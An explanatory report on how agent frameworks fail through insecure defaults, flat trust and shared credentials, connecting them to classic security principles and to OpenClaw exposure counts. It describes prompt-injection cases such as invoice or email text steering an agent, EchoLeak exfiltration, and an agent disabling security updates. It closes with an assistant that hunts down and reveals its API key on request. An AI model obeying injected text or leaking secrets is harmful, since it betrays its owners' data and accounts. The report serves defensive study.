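# Insecure defaults, flat trust and single points of failure in agent frameworks, and the security principles that address them

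## What is an agent framework, and how can its design fail?

An agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools, memory, credentials and other agents, and runs the loop in which the model acts. A language model alone only takes in and returns text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money. The framework does these things by finding requests for action in the model's output and carrying them out. People usually call the combination an AI agent, though *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that the term has no settled definition. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function or service the agent can call, such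 as a calendar, a payment system or a shell (a program that accepts typed commands).

Frameworks differ in who uses them and where they run. Developer libraries give programmers ready-made code for the loop and the connections, which they use to build their own agents. Personal assistants such as OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025, run on a user's own machine and handle that person's files, messages and accounts. Enterprise platforms such as Microsoft Copilot work inside a company's mail and documents. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code read and change software projects and run commands in a developer's environment. Pirch and colleagues left coding agents out of their study because vendors control those products' surroundings more tightly. To the researchers' knowledge, assistants like OpenClaw expose the broadest and least centrally governed attack surface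 of any publicly available agents. OpenClaw is also popular, and by May 2026 it was the sixth most-starred project on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a small company runs an invoice assistant built from ordinary parts. It reads incoming mail, looks up suppliers in a ledger and drafts payments. Many invoices arrive as PDF files, so the company has added a third-party skill for reading them. A skill is an installable package of instructions, sometimes with code, that extends what an agent can do. One morning the bookkeeper asks the assistant to draft payments for the invoices that came in that week.

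The message first reaches the gateway, the always-running process that receives messages, calls the model and dispatches its actions. The gateway checks whether the assistant should answer the sender, for instance by consulting a list of approved accounts. The framework then assembles a prompt. In the common design that Pirch and colleagues derived from OpenClaw and related frameworks, the prompt contains the agent's standing instructions, any relevant memories, descriptions of the available tools and skills, the conversation so far and the new request. The framework sends all of this to the model as one list of messages.

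The model's output may be a structured request to call a tool, here a search of the mailbox for new invoices. The framework parses the request, runs the search, appends the result to the list and sends the longer list back to the model. Later outputs might request reading a PDF, then a ledger entry, and eventually a draft payment. The loop stops when the model signals that the task is complete or the framework reaches its step limit, and the gateway delivers a closing message. The bookkeeper may see only "four payments drafted", although the list contains the text of every email and ledger entry the assistant consulted.

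The model never accesses the mailbox or the bank directly. Every action passes through the framework's code, which makes the framework a natural place to check, log or refuse actions, as the Frontier Model Forum also notes. Each tool's result joins the same list that holds the bookkeeper's request, so anything a tool returns can influence all the steps that follow. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, distinguish retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something. The invoice assistant has both, so text returned by its mailbox search can affect the payments it makes.

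### What the framework adds around the loop

Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for communication between language models and outside systems. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C, which replaced many different cables. A ledger company can write one MCP connection, and every agent that supports the standard can use it. Anthropic has since given the protocol to the Linux Foundation, and its *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 97 million monthly downloads of the protocol's developer kits. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August. The foundation adds that one request often produces several calls. For example, help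 with preparing for a meeting may draw on a calendar, recent chat messages, emails and stored documents. Each of these sources brings in more text that other people wrote.

Skills work differently from tools. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill for PDF files that closely resembles the invoice assistant's. The skill is a folder containing a main instruction file, other files and a small program that extracts the form fields from a PDF. When the agent starts, the framework puts only the skill's name and description into the prompt. If the skill seems relevant to the task, the model loads the full instructions, then any other files it needs. The agent can run the program without reading its code. A skill can therefore affect an agent through its instructions as well as its code, and Anthropic advises users to install skills only from sources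 they trust and to audit any others thoroughly.

That is a lot to ask, given that marketplaces offered over a million skills when Pirch and colleagues wrote. They also explain that a skill only describes how to reach a goal, although it is commonly mistaken for a fixed sequence of steps. The model chooses the tool calls when it uses the skill, so the same skill can lead to different actions on different days. A person who reads the instructions beforehand therefore learns more about what the skill's author suggests than about what the agent will do. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related weakness in the open standard for skills. A skill can declare which capabilities it needs, but the standard does not require frameworks to limit the skill to those capabilities, and the skill remains trusted after the user approves it once.

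A plugin is an installable extension with more access to the framework than a skill has. It runs as code inside the framework's own process, so a faulty plugin can crash the framework and a malicious one can do anything the framework can.

Memory lets an agent carry information from one session to the next. The agents that Pirch and colleagues studied store it in text files, with lasting lessons kept separate from daily notes, and compress it when the conversation grows too long for the model to process at once. During compression, an error or a planted statement can enter the lasting record and influence the agent long after its source is gone. These agents also keep their standing instructions in text files, and the instructions often include security advice. The model processes this advice like any other text, so later text can override it.

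The framework also stores the credentials (keys and passwords) for the model service, the mailbox, the ledger and the bank, and it may connect the agent to other agents. Kim and colleagues describe systems in which one model plans and another carries out the steps, and in which some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task. The model may be the easiest part to replace. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework (2026)* counts it as one of seven components, an outside service that an owner can replace without changing the code that runs the agent. Switching to a safer model therefore does not change the other six components.

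### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads something containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. The term dates from 2022, before most agents existed. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The article compares this with SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form. Programmers solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it can't mistake one for the other. A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, and it has learned to tell them apart only more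 or less reliably. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection.

In the recruiter's case, the damage is a bad score, which a person may still catch. Once a model can call tools, the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. An injected sentence in an invoice could, in principle, make the invoice assistant search the mailbox for confidential letters or draft a payment to a stranger. Commercial products have had similar weaknesses. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft Copilot send out a company's files, and Kim and colleagues note that the attack required no action by the user.

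Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after fifteen attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but more often when the attack arrived through tools and outside content, as it would in an invoice. Even a 2.0% success rate is still a concern for an assistant whose address is public, because outsiders can write to it as often as they like.

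Opinions differ on how far this progress can go. Pirch and colleagues think a model that withstands manipulation is infeasible for the foreseeable future. OpenAI is more hopeful. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it expects a maximally intelligent model to resist deception better than a human employee would. But it adds that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which uses plausible requests to deceive the target, and that filters which scan incoming text usually miss them. Both recommend designing the system so that a deceived model can do only limited harm.

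### Three faults in the design

The framework largely determines how much harm a deceived model can do. Some failures also depend largely on the framework even when nobody has deceived the model.

An insecure default is a setting that leaves a system exposed unless someone changes it. The invoice assistant has a control page where its owner can read conversations, add skills and change permissions. By default, the page asks for no password, so anyone who can reach it over the network can operate the assistant. An intruder can do this without prompt injection, so a model that resists prompt injection offers no protection. The owner can set a password, but only after learning that the page exists and is open. Pirch and colleagues found the same difficulty more widely when they tested OpenClaw and three alternatives: IronClaw, which puts security first; Nanobot, which aims for a small code base;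 and NemoClaw, Nvidia's product for running an agent inside a restricted environment. They found that secure operation required detailed knowledge of the system and careful configuration.

Flat trust means giving every input, component or agent the same authority, whatever its origin. When the invoice assistant opens a PDF, the invoice's text is added to the same list as the bookkeeper's request and has the same authority. If the text contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, nothing in the framework shows that it came from a supplier. All four agents in the study mix trusted and untrusted data in this way, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents (2026)* reports that tool results typically return to the model without any explicit mark of how far to trust them. This flat trust is what makes prompt injection effective. The same flaw can affect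 components and communication between agents. The PDF skill came from a stranger but has the same permissions as the parts the framework's makers wrote, and an agent that accepts whatever another agent sends it is also applying flat trust.

A single point of failure is one component whose failure or compromise defeats the whole system. The invoice assistant has one because the company, to simplify installation, gave it a single credential for the mailbox, the ledger and the bank connection. Anyone who steals that credential can access all three, and so can anyone who can steer the assistant while it holds the credential.

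These faults make one another worse. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describes a hypothetical procurement agent much like the invoice assistant. Its owners give it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and review that access only at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. The example isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen, but it shows how compromising a minor tool can do serious damage when the agent using it has broad permissions. The Frontier Model Forum similarly notes that an injection which does little in a tightly restricted agent could leak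 data or alter systems if the agent has wide access to files and stored credentials.

### Attackers and accidents

A threat model is a statement of who might cause harm and what they can do. For the invoice assistant, it starts with the assumption that the bookkeeper is an honest user who wants the right suppliers to get the right amounts.

The bookkeeper's attacker is an outsider who controls some of the content the assistant reads or one of the components it uses. The outsider might send an invoice, edit a web page the assistant will visit or publish a malicious PDF skill. Kim and colleagues call this attacker an external adversary and consider it the most constrained of the attackers they describe, but highly realistic. They separately consider attackers who can write directly into the user's requests and attackers who already have access to the agent's internal parts. Pirch and colleagues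 assume that the outsider has no direct access to the machine the framework runs on but knows the framework's source code and default settings, which is reasonable for open-source software.

An outsider can attack an assistant without injecting any instructions. A forged invoice with a changed account number contains only data, and an assistant that copies the number into a payment has done exactly what the bookkeeper asked. A defence that looks for suspicious commands would not detect such an invoice. Kim and colleagues list false values for payments as a separate attack.

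Finally, the model may make mistakes without any attacker. It might misread a decimal point or match an invoice to the wrong supplier, and because the framework acts on the output, it would make the wrong payment. The model may also pursue a goal in a way nobody wanted. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a server's uptime that disables security updates to avoid restarts. Limiting how much the assistant may pay, and to whom, helps against both error and theft, without anyone having to work out which is occurring.

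For that reason, Pirch and colleagues treat the model as a wholly untrusted component, whatever its quality. They draw a comparison with an operating system, which has to stay secure even when a user falls for a phishing message or installs something malicious. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* takes nearly the same position, telling operators to "assume the model can be manipulated".

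## Which security principles did earlier computing arrive at, and why?

Around 1970, operating system designers began to make a similar assumption about the programs their customers ran. Early computers had served one user at a time, so operators could isolate each job and guard it according to the sensitivity of its data. Time-sharing systems then put several users' programs in memory together and relied on the operating system to keep them apart. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) notes that this replaced visible controls with controls hidden in software. The US Air Force had commissioned the study because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine. The study panel concluded that commercial systems could not safely allow this if users wrote their own programs.

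The panel worried about what it called the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes a program to take over the machine. Manufacturers had protected their systems against accidents, such as a faulty program accessing another program's memory, because they did not expect deliberate attacks. Teams of testers had tried to break into these systems, and every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded. Fixing the flaws they found did not prove the systems secure, because testing cannot show that no flaws remain.

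In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder explain that security is difficult because a system has to prevent all unauthorised use, and proving that it does would require anticipating every possible threat. Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder collected design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

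### Eight design principles

The 1975 paper lists eight security principles, which Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces to five that Saltzer had drawn a year earlier from Multics, an early multi-user system. Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple so that people can inspect it for unwanted ways in, which normal use rarely exposes. Open design means that protection should depend on keys or passwords, not on attackers' ignorance of how the system works. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys, held by different people or programs, as a bank does for a safe-deposit box. Psychological acceptability means making protection easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly.

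The remaining four principles apply most directly to agent frameworks. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder justify it first as a way to limit damage from accidents and errors, so it is useful even without an attacker. It also simplifies investigation. If only two programs can change a payroll file, an investigator of a suspicious change has only two programs to examine. The military rule of "need-to-know" applies the same idea to people.

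The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. E. L. Glaser, who later chaired the Air Force panel, suggested this in 1965. The argument for it is that mistakes are easier to notice. If an administrator forgets to grant a permission, someone cannot work and complains. If the system instead allows everything except a list of forbidden actions, and the administrator leaves one off the list, the gap may go unnoticed because everything appears to work.

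The same reasoning applies when a check breaks down. A system fails closed if it refuses an action it cannot check, and fails open if it allows the action. The reasoning also applies to a product's default settings. A product is secure by default if it is safe as delivered and becomes less safe only when someone deliberately changes a setting.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. The system must also reliably identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by reusing an earlier approval, because the permission may have changed since. The one-time approval of agent skills is a similar shortcut.

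Least common mechanism means minimising the machinery that several users share and depend on. Shared machinery can leak information from one user to another, and a mistake in it can harm everyone. It also has to satisfy every user, which is harder than satisfying one or two. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore recommend putting a new function in a library rather than in the supervisor, the privileged program that everyone relies on. A user dissatisfied with a library function can replace it or do without it.

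Saltzer and Schroeder added two principles from physical security that they thought applied only imperfectly to computers. Work factor means comparing the effort needed to defeat a safeguard with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, which may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal but not against a computer that tries a million a second. For many safeguards this comparison is impossible, because attackers get past them by finding a mistake in the software, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that will take. Compromise recording means accepting a weaker barrier as long as a break-in leaves evidence. For example, a thief has to damage a flimsy filing cabinet to get past its strong padlock. This works less well in a computer, where a clever intruder can undo the damage and erase the evidence.

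Saltzer and Schroeder offered all of these principles as warnings. A design that departs from one needs careful review, which may show that the departure does no harm.

### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Complete mediation requires a component that checks every request. The Air Force panel proposed a reference monitor, which is small and trusted, checks requests against a policy, and cannot be bypassed by any program. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes it in terms of subjects, such as users and programs, and objects, such as files and devices. A table has a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists what that subject may do to that object. When a program asks to write to a file, the monitor looks up the cell for that program and file and refuses the request unless the cell lists permission to write.

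The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every request, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran without that confinement, so the hardware did not check every request. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either. It contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and it was not tamper-proof, since testers had broken into it several times.

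The panel called the software part of this mechanism the security kernel. In its criteria for rating computer systems, the Department of Defense (1985) used a broader term, trusted computing base, for everything that has to work correctly for the security policy to hold. This can be a compact kernel or an entire operating system. The department wanted commercial products to qualify even if they were too large to meet the third requirement, but it warned that confidence falls as the amount of trusted code grows. The current US definition, in NIST's *trusted computing base (TCB)*, still covers all the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a policy.

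These ideas do not remove single points of failure. A reference monitor is one, because anyone who controls it can defeat the whole policy. The designers responded by gathering the critical code in one place and making it small enough to examine, so that mistakes elsewhere would matter less.

A monitor that decides who may read a file cannot control what the reader does with the contents. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of people who show a tax adviser their income figures and want to stop the adviser from passing the figures to a firm that prepares mailing lists. The System Development Corporation's ADEPT system addressed part of this problem by labelling each new file with the highest classification of any data that went into it. This approach, now called information flow control, labels data by origin or sensitivity and restricts where it may go. In 1975 such systems were rare and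 their mechanisms incomplete.

### The confused deputy

A system can check every request and still carry out one it should have refused. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy gives an example from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, changing only inessential details. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler was stored in a system directory and recorded statistics about its use in a file there, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

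Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file for writing because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The operating system had checked the request against the compiler's permissions instead of the customer's. The compiler had its own permission to write in the directory and the customer's permission to write to certain files, but it had no way to specify which one to use. Hardy calls a program a confused deputy when someone can steer it into using authority that they themselves lack.

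The obvious repairs do not work well. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to any other directory, but customers had good reasons to send it elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the system directory, but that directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had a right to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code for debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but became unsafe when the operators gave the compiler a new permission.

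Least privilege would have helped only in part. If the operators had let the compiler write only to the statistics file, the billing records would have survived. But a customer could still have overwritten the statistics file by naming it, because the compiler needed permission to write to it.

Tymshare's first repair let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file grew to include fourteen logical operators. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that both identify an object and permit its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not supply one, so the compiler could not confuse the two authorities. Hardy reports that systems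 designed this way were usually smaller than conventional ones, but the article gives no measurements, and Hardy's employer had built its own operating system on capabilities.

### Defence in depth

Reference monitors and capabilities are both meant to stop a wrong action at one well-made checkpoint. Defence in depth uses several independent safeguards, so that no single failure lets the action through. It is not one of the eight principles of 1975, although separation of privilege is similar.

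Defence in depth began as a military term for holding several lines, one behind another, so that attackers who break through the first lose time and strength before they reach the next. The German army reorganised its positions on the Western Front this way in the winter of 1916–17. The US National Security Agency later promoted defence in depth as a strategy for protecting computer networks.

The comparison with warfare is loose, because an army can give up ground and retake it later, but a company cannot take back a file that a thief has copied. The layers in a computer system also need to fail for different reasons. Two services that accept the same password give little more protection than one, because anyone who steals the password can get past both.

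### Splitting up privileged programs

Many designers kept giving large programs more authority than most of their code needed. OpenSSH, which lets people log in to a computer over a network, was one such program. Its server kept superuser privileges, which give complete control of the machine, for as long as a connection lasted. It needed them for a few jobs, such as proving the server's identity and opening a terminal for the user. But the code that read messages from strangers ran with the same privileges, so a mistake there could let an outsider take control of the machine without logging in.

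*Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes dividing the OpenSSH server into two processes. An unprivileged process handles the network traffic and, before login, can access only an empty directory. For privileged operations, it sends requests to a small monitor process, which can, for example, sign a message with the server's secret key without revealing the key. The monitor accepts only requests that make sense at the current stage of the login and shuts down if it receives any other. After login, the unprivileged process gains the user's own permissions and nothing more. The developers called this design privilege separation, but it applies the principle of least privilege rather than separation of privilege, which requires two keys.

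OpenSSH's privilege separation is also an example of compartmentalisation, the division of a system into isolated parts so that a compromise stays in one of them. Provos and colleagues examined five serious flaws in earlier versions of OpenSSH and found that the new design would have contained all of them. One was in a third-party compression library, so inspecting OpenSSH's own code would not have revealed it. The developers had not known about some of the flaws when they built the separation, which makes the result more convincing than a test against known problems. About two thirds of the code, including libraries, now ran without special privileges. The developers therefore estimated that two thirds of future mistakes would not give an attacker extra privileges, although this assumes that mistakes are spread evenly through the code.

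The separation slowed OpenSSH very little. Logging in without compression took 0.767 seconds before the change and 0.774 seconds after it, and sending a 10-megabyte file took 1.989 seconds before and 1.994 seconds after. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The developers changed about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and wrote about 3,000 new ones. OpenSSH 3.3 turned the feature on by default in June 2002, as Slashdot's *OpenSSH Gets Even More Suspicious* reported. However, OpenSSH's documentation told users whose systems lacked a certain kind of shared memory to turn compression off.

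The Air Force panel saw little chance of securing a system by retrofit, but OpenSSH is a partial exception. Unix already kept one process from interfering with another, so the developers mainly had to decide which work to put in a privileged process and which in an unprivileged one. An intruder who took over the unprivileged process could still connect to other machines on the local network or use up the server's resources.

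Web browsers had the same weakness on a larger scale. They constantly process pages from strangers, and in 2008 most did so with all of the user's permissions. A flaw in the code that displayed pages could therefore let a malicious website read the user's files or install software. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explains that the team behind Chromium, the open-source basis of Google Chrome, considered perfect code almost impossible in a project that size, so they looked for a way to limit what a flaw could do.

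In *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, Barth, Jackson and Reis describe a browser split into two parts. The rendering engine turns a web page into an image and runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps it away from the user's files. The browser kernel manages files, saved passwords and network connections, and accepts only a limited set of requests from the rendering engine. The designers put most of the risky work in the sandbox. For example, the kernel downloads a website's small icon but leaves the decoding to the rendering engine, because attackers had often exploited mistakes in image decoders. Chrome adds defence in depth with measures that make flaws harder to exploit, so an attacker has to defeat those as well as the sandbox.

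To estimate the benefit of Chromium's design, Barth and colleagues examined a year of published flaws in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari and worked out which part of Chromium each would have affected. The design would have mitigated 38 of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run arbitrary code, or about 70%. They judged that more sandboxing would not have helped with most of the flaws that would have affected the browser kernel. The figures come from Chromium's own developers, who call counting flaws an imperfect measure, and they do not measure how attackers would respond to the new design.

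Chromium's designers accepted weaker protection rather than break existing websites. The browser passed 99% of 10,115 compatibility tests, and the design caused none of the failures. But plug-ins such as Flash, which played video and animation, ran outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions, because many would not have worked inside it. The sandbox also did little to protect websites from one another. An attacker who took over the rendering engine could read the cookies of every site the user visited and all the passwords saved in the browser. The designers also left some processing of network data in the browser kernel, because moving it would have slowed the browser and complicated the code.

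### Changing the settings people receive

Changing one setting can sometimes fix an insecure default, whereas splitting a program requires redesign. Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 with a firewall that was off by default. Many home computers connected directly to the internet, where other machines could reach their Windows background services. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in one of those services, without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. Microsoft had released a patch the month before, but many people had not installed it.

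Service Pack 2, a free Windows update that Microsoft released in August 2004, turned the firewall on by default. The firewall blocked unsolicited incoming connections, so it could protect a computer that had an unpatched flaw. Some games, file-sharing programs and remote administration tools stopped working until someone added an exception, and Microsoft published a list of affected programs. When a program tried to accept connections, Windows prompted the user to choose whether to keep blocking it. The protection then depended on the user understanding the prompt, which is the concern behind the principle of psychological acceptability.

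More than a decade later, a similar default exposed tens of thousands of databases running on MongoDB, a database program that many organisations run on internet servers. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), anyone could read, change or delete the contents of a MongoDB server with the default settings. By 10 January 2017, extortionists had erased at least 29,000 databases and left ransom notes in their place. Hardly anyone who paid got their data back, partly because rival extortionists kept replacing one another's notes and victims could not tell who had the data, if anyone did.

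Whether a MongoDB database was exposed, however, depended partly on where its owner had obtained the software. Duo's *Why the MongoDB ransomware shouldnt surprise anyone* points out that since version 2.6 many packaged copies had accepted connections only from the machine they ran on. Paganini (2017), in *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks*, adds that older versions did not require an administrator password, which was bad practice but less dangerous in a traditional data centre, where a firewall stood in front of the database. When an owner put the same software on a server open to the internet, neither a firewall nor a password protected it.

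Warnings had done little to reduce the number of open MongoDB databases. Researchers had already counted at least 35,000 in December 2015, according to eWeek (2017), and KrebsOnSecurity put the number at more than 52,000 on the day of its report. After a further wave of attacks in 2017, MongoDB's makers announced that version 3.6 would accept only local connections by default, however people obtained it, according to ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* (2017). The change added a step for anyone who ran the database and the program that used it on separate machines, a common arrangement. It did not add a password, so an owner who opened the database to the network still had to set one.

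### Permissions written in advance

All these measures rely on someone knowing beforehand what a program has to do. Anderson defines the reference monitor's list of permissions in terms of the user, the program's function or both. Chromium's designers could keep the rendering engine away from the user's files because displaying a page seldom requires them, and they made a specific exception for uploads. OpenSSH's monitor allows different requests before and after login, but its developers could list both sets in advance because every login goes through the same stages.

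They also had to put those lists inside the program. As Provos and colleagues explain, a sandbox imposed from outside cannot detect whether a user has logged in, so it has to permit everything that any logged-in user might need. An intruder who takes over the program gets the same permissions.

Saltzer and Schroeder found fixed permissions fairly easy to design and changeable ones much harder. In their example, to find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a certain file, one has to check O'Hara's current permissions, then whether O'Hara could change the file's permissions, or change who may change them, and so on. Withdrawing a permission is also awkward. An owner may discover that a file is sensitive while someone is using it, and cutting off access at once could disrupt that person's work. These problems become harder when programs can request permission changes while they run.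 The assumption that a program has a fixed job is even less reliable for an agent, because its user can give it a different job with every message.

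## What do agent frameworks allow before anyone changes a setting?

The makers of an agent framework have to choose its default settings without knowing what jobs the agent will get, and these settings apply until an owner changes them. They control who can reach the agent over a network, whether callers must prove who they are, whether the agent can run commands without asking, and what happens when a safeguard is missing. OpenClaw's defaults in these areas are unusually well documented in public, partly because researchers who scanned the internet for OpenClaw in early 2026 disagreed about them.

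### Who can reach the agent

OpenClaw's gateway includes a small web server that provides a control page, where the owner can chat with the agent or change its settings. The gateway can accept connections only from the machine it runs on, or it can listen on all of that machine's network interfaces, which lets other machines connect too. If the machine has a public internet address and no firewall blocks the connection, anyone online can then load the control page.

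In February 2026, the security-rating firm SecurityScorecard reported in *Beyond the Hype* that OpenClaw listened on all interfaces "out of the box", and attributed more than 40,000 exposed installations to this default. About a week earlier, *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines, had reported that the gateway listened only locally by default. The project agrees with Censys, and its *Security* page claims "conservative defaults", with container images as a deliberate exception.

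The exception explains most of the disagreement. Docker is a common tool for running containers, which package a program with the files it needs and keep it partly separate from the rest of the machine. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, a third-party code review, examined OpenClaw 2026.2.6-3, the current version at the time. The gateway listened only locally if owners installed it from the command line, unless they chose otherwise, but it listened on all interfaces if they used the project's Docker Compose file, which starts the containers with ready-made settings. The Compose file for version 2026.3.2 has the same default and also publishes the gateway's port, so connections to the host machine reach the container.

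The project had a practical reason for this. OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* explains that "local" inside a container means the container itself, so a browser on the same computer could not reach a gateway that listened only locally. But the setting that lets in the owner's browser also lets in any other machine that can reach the published port. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* warns that the owner's ordinary firewall rules for incoming connections may not apply to this traffic, because Docker sends traffic for published ports along a different path through the host's firewall.

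SecurityScorecard's statement was therefore right for Docker but wrong for the ordinary command-line installation, at least for the version current in February. There is less evidence about earlier versions. About 78% of the control pages that SecurityScorecard found carried the product's former names, Clawdbot and Moltbot, and according to the code review, those versions may have been more permissive. However, Censys was searching for those names when it described the default as local. The container default may also have changed since, because one copy of OpenClaw's settings documentation lists local-only as the default in containers too.

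Many owners also exposed their gateways by choice. In *OpenClaw (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study by the security firm Bitsight, Cruz describes a set-up program that asked where the gateway should listen. The options included local connections, all interfaces and a private network that admits only the owner's devices. The private network was the safest way to use the assistant from elsewhere, but it took extra work. Cruz found that people commonly rented a cloud server and opened the gateway to the internet instead, as many online tutorials recommended. MongoDB databases had become exposed for a similar mix of reasons.

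### How many installations were exposed

Four published counts from late January and early February 2026 range from about 21,600 to more than 135,000.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Web pages with either of the two former product names in the title | 21,639 |
| Cruz (Bitsight) | 27 January to 8 February | Distinct installations on the default port, added up over daily scans | More than 30,000 |
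| SecurityScorecard | Published 9 February | Pages with OpenClaw's title, then pages with its icon | 24,034, then 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard, as Constantinescu reported | 12 February | Internet-facing installations | More than 135,000 |

Some of the spread is real growth. Censys saw installations rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. In SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, Jeremy Turner, the firm's head of threat intelligence, says exposure normally peaks in the first scan and then declines as people apply patches. With OpenClaw, exposure kept rising because new users were installing it faster than existing users were securing it.

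The methods also differ. Censys's search missed any page that already carried the name OpenClaw, which Bitsight first saw online on 30 January. Bitsight's daily scans could find such pages, but only on the default port. Bitsight's total includes installations that had gone offline by the end of the period, so it is higher than the number online on any one day.

SecurityScorecard said its count of exposed OpenClaw systems grew from 24,034 to 40,214 within 24 hours, but it had switched from searching for titles to searching for icons, so the increase does not reflect growth alone. An icon match is also not necessarily a separate machine. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reported 28,663 distinct internet addresses from the firm's first release. SecurityScorecard's page later gave 42,900, and its breakdown by hosting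 company covered only 4,574.

The highest count is the hardest to assess. Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, describes it as a sharp jump from figures published the same day but does not explain how it was obtained. New installations seem unlikely to account for a threefold rise in so short a time. SecurityScorecard was refreshing its public dashboard every fifteen minutes, so a change in what the dashboard included could have produced much of the increase. Together, the counts support only a rough figure for early February, in the tens of thousands.

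### What a scan can and cannot show

Censys found that most of the exposed control pages it could load still required a token, a secret string that works like a password, so a stranger who finds a page can't necessarily use it. But the token may be easy to guess. When Bitsight's researchers set up their own installation, it accepted the single letter "a" as the token.

SecurityScorecard flagged 15,200 of the 42,900 addresses, or 35.4%, as apparently vulnerable to remote code execution, meaning an outsider could run commands on the machine. The project had fixed three serious flaws on 29 January, but many of the exposed installations seemed to be older than the fixes. SiliconANGLE reported a share of 63% from SecurityScorecard's first release. That release flagged 12,812 installations, about 45% of the 28,663 addresses, so the 63% must have been calculated from a different base.

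These flags are also a poor guide to how many owners were harmed. SecurityScorecard linked 549 installations to earlier security breaches in its first release and 53,300 in a later one, an increase far greater than the growth in addresses. The firm explains that such a link may mean only that the organisation hosting the machine appears in records of past breaches, so it does not show that anyone had broken into the OpenClaw installation.

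Attackers were nevertheless looking for exposed gateways. Cruz quotes researchers who put a decoy on OpenClaw's default port and received the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection, but the more sophisticated ones ignored the model and attacked the gateway directly.

An intruder who gets in can use whatever the agent can use. Bitsight's researchers demonstrated this on their own installation by asking the assistant for the secret key to its model service. The first request failed, but after a second, the assistant searched the machine until it found the key and revealed it.

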